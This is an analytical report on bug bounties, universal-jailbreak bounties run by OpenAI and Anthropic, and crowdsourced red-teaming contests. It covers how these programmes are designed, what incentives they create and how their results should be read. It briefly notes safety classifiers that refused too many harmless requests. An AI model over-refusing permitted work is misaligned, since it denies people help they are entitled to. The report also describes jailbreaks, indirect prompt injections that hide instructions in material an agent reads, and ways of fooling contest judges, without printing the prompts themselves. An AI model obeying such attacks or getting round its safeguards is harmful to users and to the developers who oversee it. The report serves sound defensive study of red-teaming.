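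The sponsor can reduce this harm by returning the deposit whenever a report describes a real problem, even if the report earns no reward or someone else reported the problem first. It could also let each new hunter have one report under review without a deposit, provided people can't easily open extra accounts.

### Other ways to screen

Screening by reputation costs an honest hunter no money. Stenberg wanted a reporting system that could set a minimum account age and limit how often people send reports, and he expected curl would eventually need to consider hunters' past behaviour too. A good record can be very informative. *A curl audit by Aisle* (Stenberg, 2026) reports that engineers at the security company Aisle, using AI tools, found 35 published vulnerabilities in curl in about a year, more than any other group or individual ever had.

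A sponsor that listens only to established hunters will miss good newcomers, who accounted for much of the increase when Google raised its rewards. Running separate public and private programmes is a reasonable compromise. GitHub split its bounty this way in July 2026 (Hale, 2026, *GitHub restructures bug bounty program following flood of AI-generated reports*).

Many programmes require a working demonstration. Producing one used to be hard, but Stenberg says it now takes "a prompt or two". The requirement is still an excellent defence against invented reports if the sponsor runs the demonstration itself, since a made-up crash won't happen on the sponsor's computer. Ethereum asks for demonstrations that work on a realistic copy of its network, preferably in a standard testing tool. A standard setup lets a sponsor automate the first check and show its staff only the reports that pass.

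The 45 findings at curl show the limits of this method, because the attached programs couldn't be used to separate the five vulnerabilities from the ordinary bugs. AI tools often find strange combinations of settings that produce an error but that nobody is likely to use, so a person still has to decide whether a demonstrated error matters.

Limits on submissions make hunters prioritise their reports without putting poorer hunters at a disadvantage. Someone with 100 possible flaws who may have only five reports open at once will probably send the best five first. Apple introduced a cap on open reports in 2026, but *Apple Caps Bug-Bounty Reports After AI Slop Flood* (Ticong, 2026) notes concerns that the cap could delay credible reports. A sponsor could reduce that risk by exempting flaws that the hunter calls critical, and withdrawing the exemption from anyone who abuses it. Curl similarly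 limits each contributor to two open proposals for code changes at a time.

AI triage is the least proven method. Computing reports that HackerOne has introduced what it calls "agentic validation capabilities", but HackerOne sells the service. The curl project's experience also gives some reason for doubt, because an AI model that judged severity as the scanner did would have let all 45 findings through. Hunters could also run a similar model and rewrite a report until it passed. AI is probably more useful for narrow jobs, such as spotting duplicates or checking that the function named in a report exists.

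### When the flaw is in an AI model

*What human hackers still do better than AI, according to HackerOne's CEO* (Zorz, 2026) reports that the number of HackerOne programmes covering AI products doubled in two years, while valid reports of AI vulnerabilities rose by 222%.

These flaws are harder to reproduce because a model can give different answers to the same prompt. If an attack works 30% of the time, a sponsor that tries it once will usually see it fail. Yet the sponsor can't rely on the hunter's own record of a success, because someone could run an ordinary prompt hundreds of times and send in the one bad answer. The sponsor has to run its own trials and announce in advance how many must succeed:

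| Successes required | Chance of accepting an attack that works 30% of the time | Chance of accepting a fluke that happens 1% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1 run | 30% | 1% |
| At least 1 in 10 runs | 97% | 10% |
| At least 3 in 20 runs | 96% | 0.1% |

Running the model twenty times to check a report costs very little, and another AI model can grade the answers, as in some red-teaming contests. The sponsor must keep the model version that the bounty hunter tested, because an update could make an honest report look false.

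The three-in-20 rule would reject a failure that happens once in 1,000 conversations, even though that could be serious in a product with millions of users. A hunter who reports a rare failure should therefore state how often it happens, and the sponsor should test that claim. If the failure rate is one in 1,000, the sponsor needs about 3,000 runs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. At one cent a run, that costs $30, less than an hour of an engineer's time.

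Automatic reproduction and submission limits suit AI flaws well. Deposits work badly if the sponsor tests an attack only once, because a hunter with a real attack that works 30% of the time would lose the deposit 70% of the time. They also work badly if hunters can lose money over a disagreement about severity, such as whether a model revealing its hidden instructions is a serious leak or harmless. If a sponsor uses deposits at all, it should keep a hunter's deposit only if the attack fails to reproduce within the announced number of trials.

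The sponsor needs people to judge severity consistently. Curl compares new flaws with recent ones, publishes its guidelines, and lets anyone challenge its assessments (Stenberg, 2026, *Scrutinize our assessments*). An AI laboratory can publish its guidelines and some harmless examples, but it can't safely publish a prompt that makes its model explain how to build a weapon. It could instead let hunters appeal to a few outside experts who have agreed to keep the details secret.

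## Bounties for universal jailbreaks

A universal jailbreak is a single method that gets a model past its safeguards across a set of forbidden questions. Laboratories worry about these more than about jailbreaks that get one forbidden answer, which do limited damage. OpenAI and Anthropic both pay outsiders to find universal jailbreaks, mostly in biology. Their terms set who may enter, what counts as success, how much the finder is paid and what must stay secret.

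### OpenAI's biology bounty

OpenAI started in July 2025 with ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that can carry out tasks on a computer. In *Agent bio bug bounty* (2025), OpenAI offered $25,000 to the first person to find a single prompt that got answers to all ten of its biological and chemical safety questions, and $10,000 to the first team to do so with several prompts. The single prompt had to work in a clean chat, with no earlier messages to prepare the model. Applicants described their experience and sent a 150-word plan. Accepted applicants had to sign a confidentiality agreement covering every prompt, answer and finding.

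OpenAI's *GPT‑5 bio bug bounty* (2025) kept the same prizes but also required the winning prompt to avoid triggering OpenAI's moderation system. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) cut the number of questions to five, dropped the guaranteed second prize, and covered the model only in Codex Desktop, OpenAI's coding application. In July, OpenAI (2026) doubled the main prize and turned the bounty into a standing private programme that moves on to each new frontier model.

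| Model | Announced | Questions | Prize for one prompt | Prize for several prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT agent | July 2025 | 10 | $25,000 | $10,000 |
| GPT-5 | September 2025 | 10 | $25,000 | $10,000 |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 5 | $25,000, then $50,000 | At OpenAI's discretion |
| GPT-5.6 onwards | July 2026 | Not stated | $50,000 | At OpenAI's discretion |

A universal jailbreak for five questions is easier to find than one for ten questions of the same difficulty. A prompt with an independent 80% chance of working on each question would work on all five 33% of the time and on all ten 11% of the time. The real difference is probably smaller, because a prompt that works on one question is likely to work on similar ones.

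When OpenAI announced later rounds, it didn't name a winner of any earlier one. The larger prize might mean that nobody had claimed the $25,000, but OpenAI gave no reason for the increase, and the confidentiality agreement would stop a winner from describing a successful jailbreak.

### Anthropic's claimed and unclaimed prizes

Anthropic has published more results. In summer 2024, its *Expanding our model safety bug bounty program* offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak of safeguards the company had not yet released. These were classifiers, smaller AI systems that check the main model's inputs and outputs and block dangerous material. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that 183 people spent more than 3,000 hours over two months trying to get answers to ten forbidden questions. Nobody found one jailbreak that worked on all ten. However, the classifiers refused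 too many harmless requests to be practical.

In February 2025 Anthropic let anyone try for a week to make a public demo answer eight questions about chemical weapons. On the third day it added prizes of $10,000 for the first person to pass all eight and $20,000 for the first to do so with a universal jailbreak. In total, 339 people spent about 3,700 hours on the demo. Four of them passed all eight questions, all in the last two days. Anthropic judged that one of the four had a universal jailbreak and another had a borderline case. It paid both prizes and gave a further $25,000, which it hadn't promised, to the two who had missed them, bringing the total to $55,000.

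If the demo had lasted five days, Anthropic could have reported that nobody had beaten it. The comparison with the earlier test isn't exact, because the questions and apparently the classifiers were different. Participants also learned immediately whether an answer was detailed enough, and Anthropic didn't repair the classifiers during the week. A real attacker would get slower feedback and face defences that change.

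The rewards have since risen. Anthropic (2025) offered up to $25,000 in May 2025, but gave no results when it closed the round and moved participants to a newer model. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program*, which is still open to applications, pays up to $35,000 for each new universal jailbreak that extracts information about biological threats.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes two further bounties, this time for safeguards against cyberattacks. In the private one, participants attacked Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026. In the public one, they attacked similar safeguards on an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. The results so far look like this:

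| Anthropic's test | Effort | Universal jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|
| First classifiers, invited participants | Over 3,000 hours | None |
| Public demo | About 3,700 hours | One |
| Improved classifiers | 1,700 hours, 198,000 attempts | None |
| Public cyber bounty | About 1,000 hours, 100,000 attempts | None |
| Private cyber bounty | 2,000 submissions | None |

The third row comes from Anthropic's account of its improved classifiers, which also mentions one high-risk vulnerability. In the public cyber bounty, participants found two jailbreaks that each worked on a single, fairly simple task. Participants in the private bounty found none, and Anthropic began paying them by the hour, partly to keep them interested.

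At Fable 5's launch, Anthropic said its bounty had "produced no universal jailbreaks in over 1,000 hours of testing", as ITPro reports. The system card attributes about 1,000 hours to the public bounty, which tested the older model. At the public bounty's rate of 100 attempts an hour, the 2,000 submissions on Fable 5 would have taken only about 20 hours, although private participants may have spent longer on each.

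### Rules for hunters who know more than the sponsor

A participant with a doctorate in biology could make a model look dangerous by supplying most of the answer. The sponsor wants to know what the model adds, so it asks for one prompt that works on every question, which leaves participants less room to help with any particular one. Anthropic called one of the demo entries borderline because the participant had to give the model parts of the last answer.

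The answers also have to be useful. In the tests described in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), an AI grader compared each answer with the same model's answer without safeguards, and counted it as a success if it scored at least half as well. This check is sensible because some jailbreaks also make the model worse at science. Anthropic found that certain methods cut a model's score on a test of advanced science questions from 74% to as low as 32%.

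Anthropic's standing programme shows its questions only to people it has accepted. A public list would reveal to attackers what a laboratory considers most dangerous. But a bounty hunter who has seen the questions can still design a prompt around them that may fail on other questions. The sponsor could withhold half of the questions and test submitted prompts on them.

Vetting is necessary because a successful hunter ends up with dangerous information and a way to get more. Unlike a bookmaker, who turns away customers likely to win, a laboratory wants to turn away people who would misuse what they find, though it may lose some skilled people too. OpenAI asks for an applicant's affiliation and experience, so a talented amateur with neither may not get in. Anthropic gave a more practical reason for inviting participants, which was to give them timely feedback. That is hard to do when anyone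 can submit, as curl found.

The confidentiality agreement keeps a jailbreak from spreading before the laboratory can fix it. Anthropic forbids participants to disclose jailbreaks without its permission, even those it has fixed. It doesn't explain why, but a jailbreak that no longer works on one model may still work on a competitor's. An agreement can deter a careless participant, but somebody who plans to sell a jailbreak to criminals won't worry much about breaking a contract. The laboratory must rely on vetting to keep that person out.

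OpenAI's rule against setting off moderation limits the main prize to attacks its systems would miss. If an attack raises an alarm, the company can investigate and close the account.

Paying only the first winner discourages duplicate claims and delay, as it does in software bounties, but it can give teams little reason to enter. If 20 equally good teams compete for $25,000 and one is sure to win, each team's expected winnings are $1,250, or $12.50 an hour for 100 hours of work. Once a team wins, the others are promised nothing for finding a different jailbreak. Anthropic's standing programme avoids this problem by paying for each new jailbreak.

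Both companies reward partial successes at their discretion, since they can't list every useful one in advance. Hunters therefore have to guess what a partial success will earn. Suppose a hunter has a 5% chance of winning the $25,000 prize and a 30% chance of solving most but not all of the questions. A guaranteed $5,000 for a partial success would raise the hunter's expected earnings from $1,250 to $2,750. OpenAI's original $10,000 second prize gave hunters some of that certainty.

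A laboratory also has to watch for people who join for the free access. Anthropic gives participants in its standing programme free use of its latest model, but only for authorised testing. *Constitutional Classifiers++* counted attempts only from users whose requests the classifiers had refused more than 5% of the time, because others might have been using the model for something else.

### Pay, scope and secrecy

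The pay is low for such specialised work. If one of the 183 people in Anthropic's first test had won the $15,000, the group would have averaged less than $5 an hour. Even the demo, with its unplanned extra prizes, paid only about $15 an hour. OpenAI's separate bounty for ordinary security flaws now pays up to $172,000 for exceptional critical findings, according to Pogorelec (2026), in *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*. That is more than three times its biology prize. The risk that a very large prize might tempt an employee to tip off a friend can't justify the whole difference, because it applies to security flaws too.

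The bounties' scope is also narrow. Three days after Fable 5's launch, the US government put export controls on the model because researchers at Amazon had found a way around some of its cyber safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended the model for everyone until July 1. Anthropic's own tests showed that weaker models could find the same software flaws, and it classed the jailbreak as minor.

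Anthropic may well be right about that, and nobody had reported a universal jailbreak of Fable 5 by then. But a sponsor that pays mainly for universal jailbreaks will learn less about narrow ones, and a narrow one took Fable 5 off the market for nearly three weeks.

The sponsor also decides whether a claim is valid. Kovacs reports that when an outside researcher claimed to have jailbroken Fable 5, Anthropic replied that the model hadn't produced some of the outputs and that the rest contained only general information from public sources. In its standing programme, Anthropic pays according to its "sole criteria and discretion", and participants can't publish a rejected jailbreak without permission. Outsiders can't easily tell whether a company has wrongly rejected good claims or received only bad ones.

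The laboratories can't safely publish the prompts and answers, but they could publish the number of participants, how long they worked, the number of full claims and the reason for each rejection. Anthropic published some of this for the demo. Outside experts could also check a random sample of rejected claims in private.

A published severity scale would make decisions more predictable. Anthropic has drafted a scale from 0 to 4 for cyber jailbreaks. The rating depends on how much the jailbreak adds to an attacker's existing tools, how many tasks it works on, how easily someone could turn it into an attack, and how easily an attacker could learn of it. Anthropic can raise the calculated rating but not lower it, which would protect hunters if Anthropic paid them by the scale.

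A sponsor who uses the scale to set rewards should leave out the rating for how easily attackers could learn of a technique, and use that rating only to decide how urgently to respond. A technique that a trusted reporter keeps secret can score zero on it, while one that is already public gets full marks, so a bounty hunter could earn more by leaking a jailbreak before reporting it.

### What an unclaimed prize shows

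Suppose q is the chance, before the bounty starts, that the model has a universal jailbreak that somebody could find. Let d be the chance that the bounty would bring it to light if it exists. If nobody claims the prize, Bayes' rule gives the remaining chance that there is one:

q(1 − d) / (1 − qd)

Starting from 50%, the result depends heavily on d:

| Chance that the bounty would reveal a jailbreak | Chance that one exists if nobody claims the prize |
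|---|---|
| 20% | 44% |
| 60% | 29% |
| 90% | 9% |

A programme might have an 80% chance of attracting somebody who can find the jailbreak and a 75% chance that this person then finds and reports it, which gives a 60% chance of revealing it. If strict vetting cuts the first chance to 40%, and low pay or awkward access cuts the second to 50%, the chance of revealing the jailbreak falls to 20%. The prize would then go unclaimed more often, but an unclaimed prize would be much weaker evidence that the model has no universal jailbreak.

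Anthropic acknowledges several such limits in its cyber bounties. Participants had no API access, so they couldn't automate attacks on a large scale, and they couldn't go back a step when a safeguard blocked them. Identity checks and a short timetable also reduced the number of attempts in the private bounty.

Specialists outside the bounties achieved more than the public did in about 1,000 hours, which suggests that hours are a poor measure of how thorough a search was. Within a few hours, testers at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, had a jailbreak that worked on single questions about cyberattacks. About two days later it sometimes worked for several steps of a longer task, though they couldn't reliably complete whole tasks. Trajectory Labs, a testing company, spent five days adapting a method that exploited a flaw in the Firefox browser, using Opus 4.8 with safeguards very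 similar to Fable 5's. Neither group had a universal jailbreak, so the bounty's main result stands.

A sponsor can estimate d by giving the same hunters something they should be able to break, as with planted bugs in software. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) similarly runs the same searches on several companies' models, and counts a jailbreak as universal if it works more than 75% of the time in at least one area of misuse. The searches found many universal jailbreaks in Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, but none in Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. The results on the first two models show that the searches can find jailbreaks, so their failure on the other two is better evidence than an unclaimed prize alone.

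A laboratory could include a deliberately weakened model in its bounty. If hunters broke it only 20% of the time, they would probably do no better against the real model.

Several unclaimed prizes in a row may be weaker evidence that no jailbreak exists than they seem. If three bounties on the same model each had an independent 20% chance of revealing any jailbreak that existed, and nobody claimed them, the chance that one exists would fall from 50% to 34%. If all three excluded the same people, and only those people could have found it, the later rounds would add no evidence. OpenAI carried its earlier applicants over into the standing programme, and Anthropic began its May 2025 round with researchers from the year before, though both companies also accepted new people. A new model or a new set of classifiers also makes the older results less relevant.

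People outside the company know even less, because they may not hear about a successful claim. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a jailbreak exists and, if it does, a 60% chance that a bounty reveals it, but the company would announce only half of successful claims. The chance that a jailbreak exists falls to 29% for staff who know that nobody claimed the prize, but only to 41% for outsiders who have heard nothing.

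### Bounty results in a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) presents one for an imaginary company whose model could help a novice cause large-scale harm. It defines a novice as someone with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000 to spend.

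The company asks experts to write a representative set of harmful requests. Each member of a red team then tries to get the model to fulfil them, and the company records how many requests that person has completed over time. It separately tests how much time an attacker would lose to account bans, and adds that to the total. Finally, it estimates how many people would still attempt the harm if they first had to spend that long getting past the safeguards.

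Suppose the numbers for 1,000 people who might want to cause the harm were:

| Situation | Time needed | People willing to spend that long |
|---|---|---|
| No AI model | 40 weeks | 50 |
| Model without safeguards | 20 weeks | 200 |
| Safeguards that take 15 weeks to evade | 35 weeks | 70 |
| Safeguards that take 3 weeks to evade | 23 weeks | 170 |

If the red team needs 15 weeks but attackers need only three, the company will conclude that releasing the model adds 20 attempts when it really adds 120. The argument depends on the red team being at least as good at evading safeguards as the attackers it stands in for. Clymer and colleagues state explicitly that red-teamers must be more competent on average than novice attackers and have competitive resources and good incentives. The company also has to show that the safeguards it tested are no stronger than the ones it will use.

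Vetted bounty hunters are probably more skilled than the average novice. The claim about resources is harder to defend if hunters can't automate their attacks and a criminal can. Effort is a problem too. Clymer and colleagues count a misuse attempt only if the novice spends more than two weeks on it, or about 80 hours full-time. Participants in Anthropic's first classifier test averaged about 16 hours each. Some surely did much more, but the total of 3,000 hours doesn't show how many worked as long as a determined attacker would.

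Even many hours of failed attempts don't rule out rare successes. If jailbreaks turned up at a constant rate, finding none in 3,000 hours would still be consistent, at the usual 95% confidence level, with a rate of one per 1,000 hours. Once the model is public, attackers might together spend 10,000 hours on it. At that rate they would find about ten jailbreaks, and they need to find and share only one.

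An all-or-nothing prize can also leave out data that the safety case needs on how long it takes to get each answer, because a hunter who has solved four questions out of five may have no reason to report them. A company could pay $5,000 for each question and more for faster solutions, provided it records the time itself. In the *Constitutional Classifiers++* tests, participants reported their own development time, and a hunter who expected a bonus for speed would be tempted to understate it.

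In the imaginary company's plan, the bounty continues after release. When somebody reports a jailbreak, the company adds it to the training data for the model and its classifiers, which it updates every 24 hours. It also keeps estimating the risk a month ahead and restricts access to the model if it can't repair the safeguards in time.

The company also buys jailbreaks on the black market if the price falls to what a novice might pay. A $25,000 prize is too low by that standard, because a novice could have nearly $30,000 to spend. OpenAI's $50,000 prize is more than one such buyer could pay, but a seller could get $60,000 by selling the same jailbreak to ten people for $6,000 each. Frequent repairs make the prize more competitive, because buyers will pay less for a jailbreak that may stop working the next day.

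## Crowdsourced red-teaming contests

A red-teaming contest shares its prize money among many people who find many failures, whereas a jailbreak bounty offers a large sum that perhaps nobody will win. The contest runs for a fixed period, ranks the contestants, and usually relies on software to judge their attacks, because people couldn't read hundreds of thousands of them in time.

Red-teaming contests receive most of their attacks early. *APort Vault* (2026) describes one in which people tried to talk an AI banking agent into making forbidden payments. It ran from March to August 2026 and nobody won the top prize of $5,000, but 97.7% of the 4,371 attacks arrived in the first week.

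The best-known early contests took place at DEF CON, an annual hacker convention in Las Vegas. In August 2023, more than 2,000 people attacked models from eight companies in 50-minute turns, earning points for completing set challenges. The 2024 event was closer to a bounty. Contestants wrote reports on one open model, OLMo, and a panel representing its developer decided which reports would earn cash. A third event followed in 2025.

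### The 2025 agent challenge

Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems, ran the AI Agent Red Teaming Challenge from March 8 to April 6, 2025. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes the contest's 44 simulated scenarios. In each one, contestants tried to make an AI agent with access to tools break its rules, for example by getting a medical clerk agent to reveal another patient's records. New scenarios appeared each week. The 22 models had code names, so contestants weren't officially told which company's model they were attacking.

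Almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts, 62,137 of which succeeded. Every model failed repeatedly. Gray Swan (2025) reports that success rates ranged from 1.47% against Claude 3.7 Sonnet in its reasoning mode to 6.49% against Llama 3.3 70B. Indirect attacks, which hide instructions in material that the agent reads, worked much more often than direct ones.

The contest paid $171,800 to 161 people, or $2.76 per successful attack. Google paid an average of $4,175 per software bug after raising its rewards. The contest's low price is reasonable because many of the successful attacks exploited the same weakness.

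Gray Swan has since run larger contests. In October 2026 it opened one on indirect attacks with $300,000 in prizes from Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI, according to Kahn (2026), in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*. The figures below also draw on Gray Swan's account of its first contest, on Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, and on Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*:

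| Contest | Prize pool | Contestants | Attempts | Successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First contest, September–October 2024 | $40,000 | 631 | 100,000 | Not stated |
| Agent challenge, March–April 2025 | $171,800 | Almost 2,000 | 1.8 million | 62,137 |
| Indirect attacks, published March 2026 | $40,000 | 464 | 271,588 | 8,648 |
| Hazard Hunt, November 2026 | Not stated | 4,508 | 5.7 million | 157,308 |

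(The last row appears to cover that contest alone, and it counts messages, while the agent challenge counted chats.)

### What each prize rewards

The agent challenge had prizes for total successes, for speed, and for being first to break a particular model in a particular scenario. It also rewarded beginners and people who noticed models refusing harmless requests.

A prize for total successes encourages people to repeat one trick. The challenge limited this by ranking people on "unique breaks". The five leaders all finished with 924, which is 22 models times 42 scenarios, so they had probably broken every combination that counted. Speed then decided their order, so the ranking couldn't show whether a leader had found 40 different attacks or one that worked everywhere.

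The ranking also accounted for little of the money. The top ten contestants earned $53,712 between them, but only $10,000 of that was for their final places. The person who came fourth earned the most, $9,262.

As in a bounty, a prize for the first success discourages copying and delay, but it favours people who have prepared their methods in advance and can start as soon as a target opens.

Equal prizes also draw effort towards weak models. In the contest that Dziemian and colleagues studied, people needed about 12 attempts per success against Gemini 2.5 Pro and about 200 against Claude Opus 4.5. The harder successes were more informative. Attacks that had beaten Opus 4.5 worked 44% to 81% of the time on the other models, while none of the successful attacks on Qwen3 VL, a weaker model, that the researchers tried on Opus 4.5 worked. An organiser could reasonably pay 17 times as much for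 a success against Opus 4.5 as for one against Gemini, to reflect the difference in attempts needed.

Prizes for novelty or severity come closest to rewarding what a sponsor wants, but somebody has to judge the entries, and contestants will dispute the results. Software can help by grouping attacks with similar wording, as researchers did after both of these contests. But if prize money depended on the grouping, contestants would reword the same idea to make it count as new.

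### Using one good method slowly

Suppose a contest adds five targets a week for four weeks and pays $200 for each target a contestant breaks. One contestant has a general method that works on all 20.

If she explains the method in the first week, she earns $1,000 for the five open targets, and the sponsor blocks the method before the next targets open. If she instead disguises it as a series of unrelated tricks, she can keep using it. With a 20% chance each week that somebody else reports the method, she earns an average of $1,000 + $800 + $640 + $512 = $2,952 over four weeks. She can't lose by disguising the method, because she collects the first $1,000 either way. Meanwhile, the sponsor may not learn for a month that it has a general problem.

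Here is how some other rules would change her choice:

| Rule | Explain at once | Use slowly |
|---|---|---|
| $200 per target | $1,000 | $2,952 |
| Prizes halve each week | $1,000 | $1,624 |
| No pay for later variants, but half escape detection | $1,000 | $1,976 |
| Sponsor tests an explained method on all 20 targets and pays for each it breaks | $4,000 | $2,952 |

Explaining at once is better only under the last rule, where waiting a week would lower her average from $4,000 to $3,400. The sponsor doesn't need to pay full price for the 15 unopened targets, since anything above about $130 each would be enough.

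That rule requires the sponsor to prepare every target before the contest starts. Opening all 20 on the first day would work too, because she could use the method on all of them immediately. But weekly targets give people a reason to come back.

Something like the many-copies problem does occur. Dziemian and colleagues found 63 nearly identical successful attacks from one person, covering 21 scenarios and nine models. There is no sign that this person was deliberately going slowly.

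### Fooling the judge

A contestant can also win by getting the judge to accept a failed attack. In most scenarios of the indirect-attack contest, a program checked whether the agent had taken the forbidden action, and an AI model scored the agent's final reply. The AI judge didn't receive the attacker's text, so contestants couldn't address it directly, but they could still influence the reply it scored. The two scenarios that relied on the AI judge alone were probably the easiest to game.

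Honest mistakes by judges matter most for the models that best resist attack. Contestants sent 67,634 attacks for judging, and 8,648 were counted as successes. If the judges wrongly accepted 1% of the failed attacks, about 600 of those successes, or 7%, would be false. Attacks on Opus 4.5 succeeded only about 60 times in 12,000 attempts. If contestants sent a quarter of those attempts for judging, as they did across the contest, the same error rate would make about 30 of the 60 successes false.

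The agent challenge let contestants appeal to experts at the UK AI Security Institute. Appeals mainly correct wrong rejections, because contestants have no reason to appeal against a win. An organiser should also check a random sample of accepted attacks and rerun the ones that decide large prizes.

The *Gen AI Red Team Challenge* from GSMA, the mobile industry's trade body, randomly assigns three human judges to each submission and requires two to approve it. If each judge independently makes a mistake 10% of the time, the majority is wrong only 2.8% of the time. Random assignment also makes it hard for entrants to arrange for a friend to judge their work. Three people couldn't review 67,634 submissions, but they could review the few dozen that win the most money.

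### Shared methods and extra accounts

The top five places in the agent challenge paid $2,000, $1,750, $1,500, $1,250 and $1,000. With prizes like these, a contestant whose method broke every target could collect all $7,500 by entering under five names, or could sell the method to four friends. The tie at 924 is not evidence that this happened, since any strong enough contestant would reach that maximum. Awarding prizes for the first success removes most of the gain, because only one account can be first.

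Organisers usually ban sharing solutions and using multiple accounts. Wintermute's *Rules* (2025), for a contest run by the trading firm, forbid both, as well as sharing hints. Such rules are hard to enforce, as bookmakers have found with customers who bet through other people.

AIMS's *Predictive AI Evaluation Competition*, run by a Stanford group, goes further. Each person must register by name and may join only one team. The organisers review the top entries by hand, and the top ten teams must publish their code to appear in the final ranking, so that others can check it for copying. The code is safe to publish because contestants are predicting which questions AI systems will answer correctly. A red-teaming contest can't safely publish working attacks, but an independent reviewer could compare the finalists' entries privately.

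### Sponsors with models in the contest

Anthropic proposed the indirect-attack contest and commented on its design, and its model, Opus 4.5, came first. Other evidence supports the result. Claude models also did best in the agent challenge, and Opus 4.5 stayed well ahead when the researchers replayed a fixed set of attacks on every model. The organisers gave the models different random names for each contestant, which made it harder to target a competitor.

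Hiding model names is only a partial defence, as it is on Arena. A sponsor's employees who recognised their own model from its answers could lower its attack success rate by making thousands of attempts they expected to fail. Another 12,000 failures would have cut Opus 4.5's rate from 0.5% to 0.25%. Removing duplicates wouldn't prevent this if the organiser only looked for exact copies. Replaying a fixed set of attacks on every model makes the rate much harder to dilute.

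Sponsors can also influence what the public sees. At the laboratories' request, Gray Swan withheld the names of seven of the 22 models in the agent challenge. Those models had success rates of 3.0% to 4.6%, which were neither the best nor the worst. Gray Swan also helps laboratories test their models before release, so some of the companies it ranks are its customers.

### Saving a method for later

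Gray Swan gives laboratories the successful attacks on their own models, so a method used in one contest may no longer work in the next. The prize pool rose from $40,000 in its first contest on indirect attacks to $300,000 in its second. A contestant who expected to win the same share of either pool would have gained by saving a method for the second contest if it had more than about a 13% chance of still working.

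People with a method that also produces dangerous biology answers could take it to Anthropic's standing bounty instead. The bounty pays up to $35,000 for a universal jailbreak, nearly four times the most anyone in the top ten of the agent challenge earned.

An organiser could discourage participants from holding back attacks by paying them again when their old attacks work on new models. The organiser may need to rerun those attacks anyway to measure progress. It would also help to keep prize pools steady and avoid announcing a large increase months ahead.

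### A few people do most of the work

In the indirect-attack contest, about 50 of the 464 contestants accounted for 88% of the activity. Researchers found five groups of nearly identical attacks that worked across several scenarios, and four of these groups each came from a single person. In the agent challenge, the top ten contestants, about 0.5% of the field, won 31% of the prize money. At the Hazard Hunt, 1,179 of the 4,508 contestants (about 26%) succeeded at least once.

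Much of this concentration came from persistence rather than skill. The 88% figure applies to attempts as well as successes, which suggests that the busiest contestants succeeded about as often per attempt as everyone else, though they may have chosen harder targets.

An organiser therefore needs many contestants mainly because it can't tell in advance which few will be useful. According to Kahn, the best contestant in Gray Swan's early contests was a lawyer from Melbourne. Vetting applicants for technical experience might have excluded that lawyer.

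A contest also needs varied contestants. Singapore's technology regulator, IMDA (2026), reports that contestants took 1.09 hours and needed 58 techniques to succeed in English, while in Khmer a simple question worked immediately. If no Khmer speaker had entered, the contest would have missed the easiest failure.

### How the instructions change the findings

The organiser's wording of the task may also affect what contestants find. Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) tested this with AI attackers in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*. They took five sets of instructions from human red-teaming exercises run by organisations such as Anthropic, Meta and Gray Swan, and rewrote each set for three kinds of harm and three levels of detail, making 45 versions. An AI model wrote 100 attacks from each version, and the researchers used them on five target models, for 22,500 attacks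 in all, of which 20,812 remained after they dropped faulty responses.

| Feature of the instructions | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Names a broad harm / a narrower one / one specific example | 18.3% / 16.1% / 17.3% |
| Short / medium / long | 18.0% / 14.9% / 19.2% |
| Without examples / with examples | 14.4% / 21.7% |
| Without a definition of harm / with one | 18.7% / 15.1% |

The averages for level of detail combine harms with different results. The most specific instructions did best for psychological harm, at 22.7%, but worst for physical harm and harm to people's autonomy.

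The researchers set the level of detail themselves, so that comparison is a real experiment. The comparisons involving examples and definitions are weaker evidence because those features came with the original instructions, and with only five originals, some other difference between them could explain the results. Nobody has shown that people respond the way the AI attackers did.

Feffer and colleagues also estimated that switching to a different kind of harm typically changed the odds of success by a factor of 1.24, compared with 1.31 for switching target models. They conclude that the choice of harm matters nearly as much as the choice of model. That may not hold for a wider range of models, because their five targets came from only two developers, whereas success rates at the Hazard Hunt ran from 0.3% to 11.4%.

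An organiser can test how its instructions affect the results by publishing them and giving different versions to contestants at random. If contestants with one version find many more failures, the organiser learns about the effect of its wording as well as about the models.

### Reading a success rate

The agent challenge produced several very different figures for the same models:

| Measure | Result |
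|---|---|
| Share of all chats in which an attack succeeded | 3.5% |
| Average success rate per user session | 12.7% |
| Scenarios broken by one try with a selected attack | 20% to 60%, depending on the model |
| Scenarios broken at least once during the contest | 100% |

These figures don't measure how often an agent fails in ordinary use, because most users aren't trying to make it fail. Estimating failures from hidden instructions would also require knowing how often an agent encounters them. If one document in 100,000 contained an attack and 0.5% of attacks worked, the agent would fail on average once in 20 million documents. But if a determined attacker could make 1,000 independent attempts at the same success rate, at least one would almost certainly work.

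Contest conditions also differ from real ones. In the indirect-attack contest, contestants could see the whole conversation and knew which action to aim for, and the organisers asked companies to switch off extra filters. Dziemian and colleagues therefore call their success rates an upper bound for single-turn attacks. That is probably right for a typical attacker, though a better one might beat the contestants' average.

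Contests are most useful for comparing models that faced the same scenarios, rules and people. Between 130 and 160 contestants attacked most of the models in the indirect-attack contest, so the difference between attack success rates of 0.5% and 8.5% is meaningful. Small differences are less informative. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest attack success rate during the contest, but two other models did worse when the attacks were replayed. Timing can also affect results. OpenAI's o3 joined the agent challenge late, when contestants already had practice, which may have raised its rate.

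Comparisons between contests are much less reliable. Success rates per attempt were 3.5% in the agent challenge, 3.2% in the indirect-attack contest and 2.8% at the Hazard Hunt, but the models, tasks and contestants all differed. To measure progress, an organiser would have to include an old model in each new contest.

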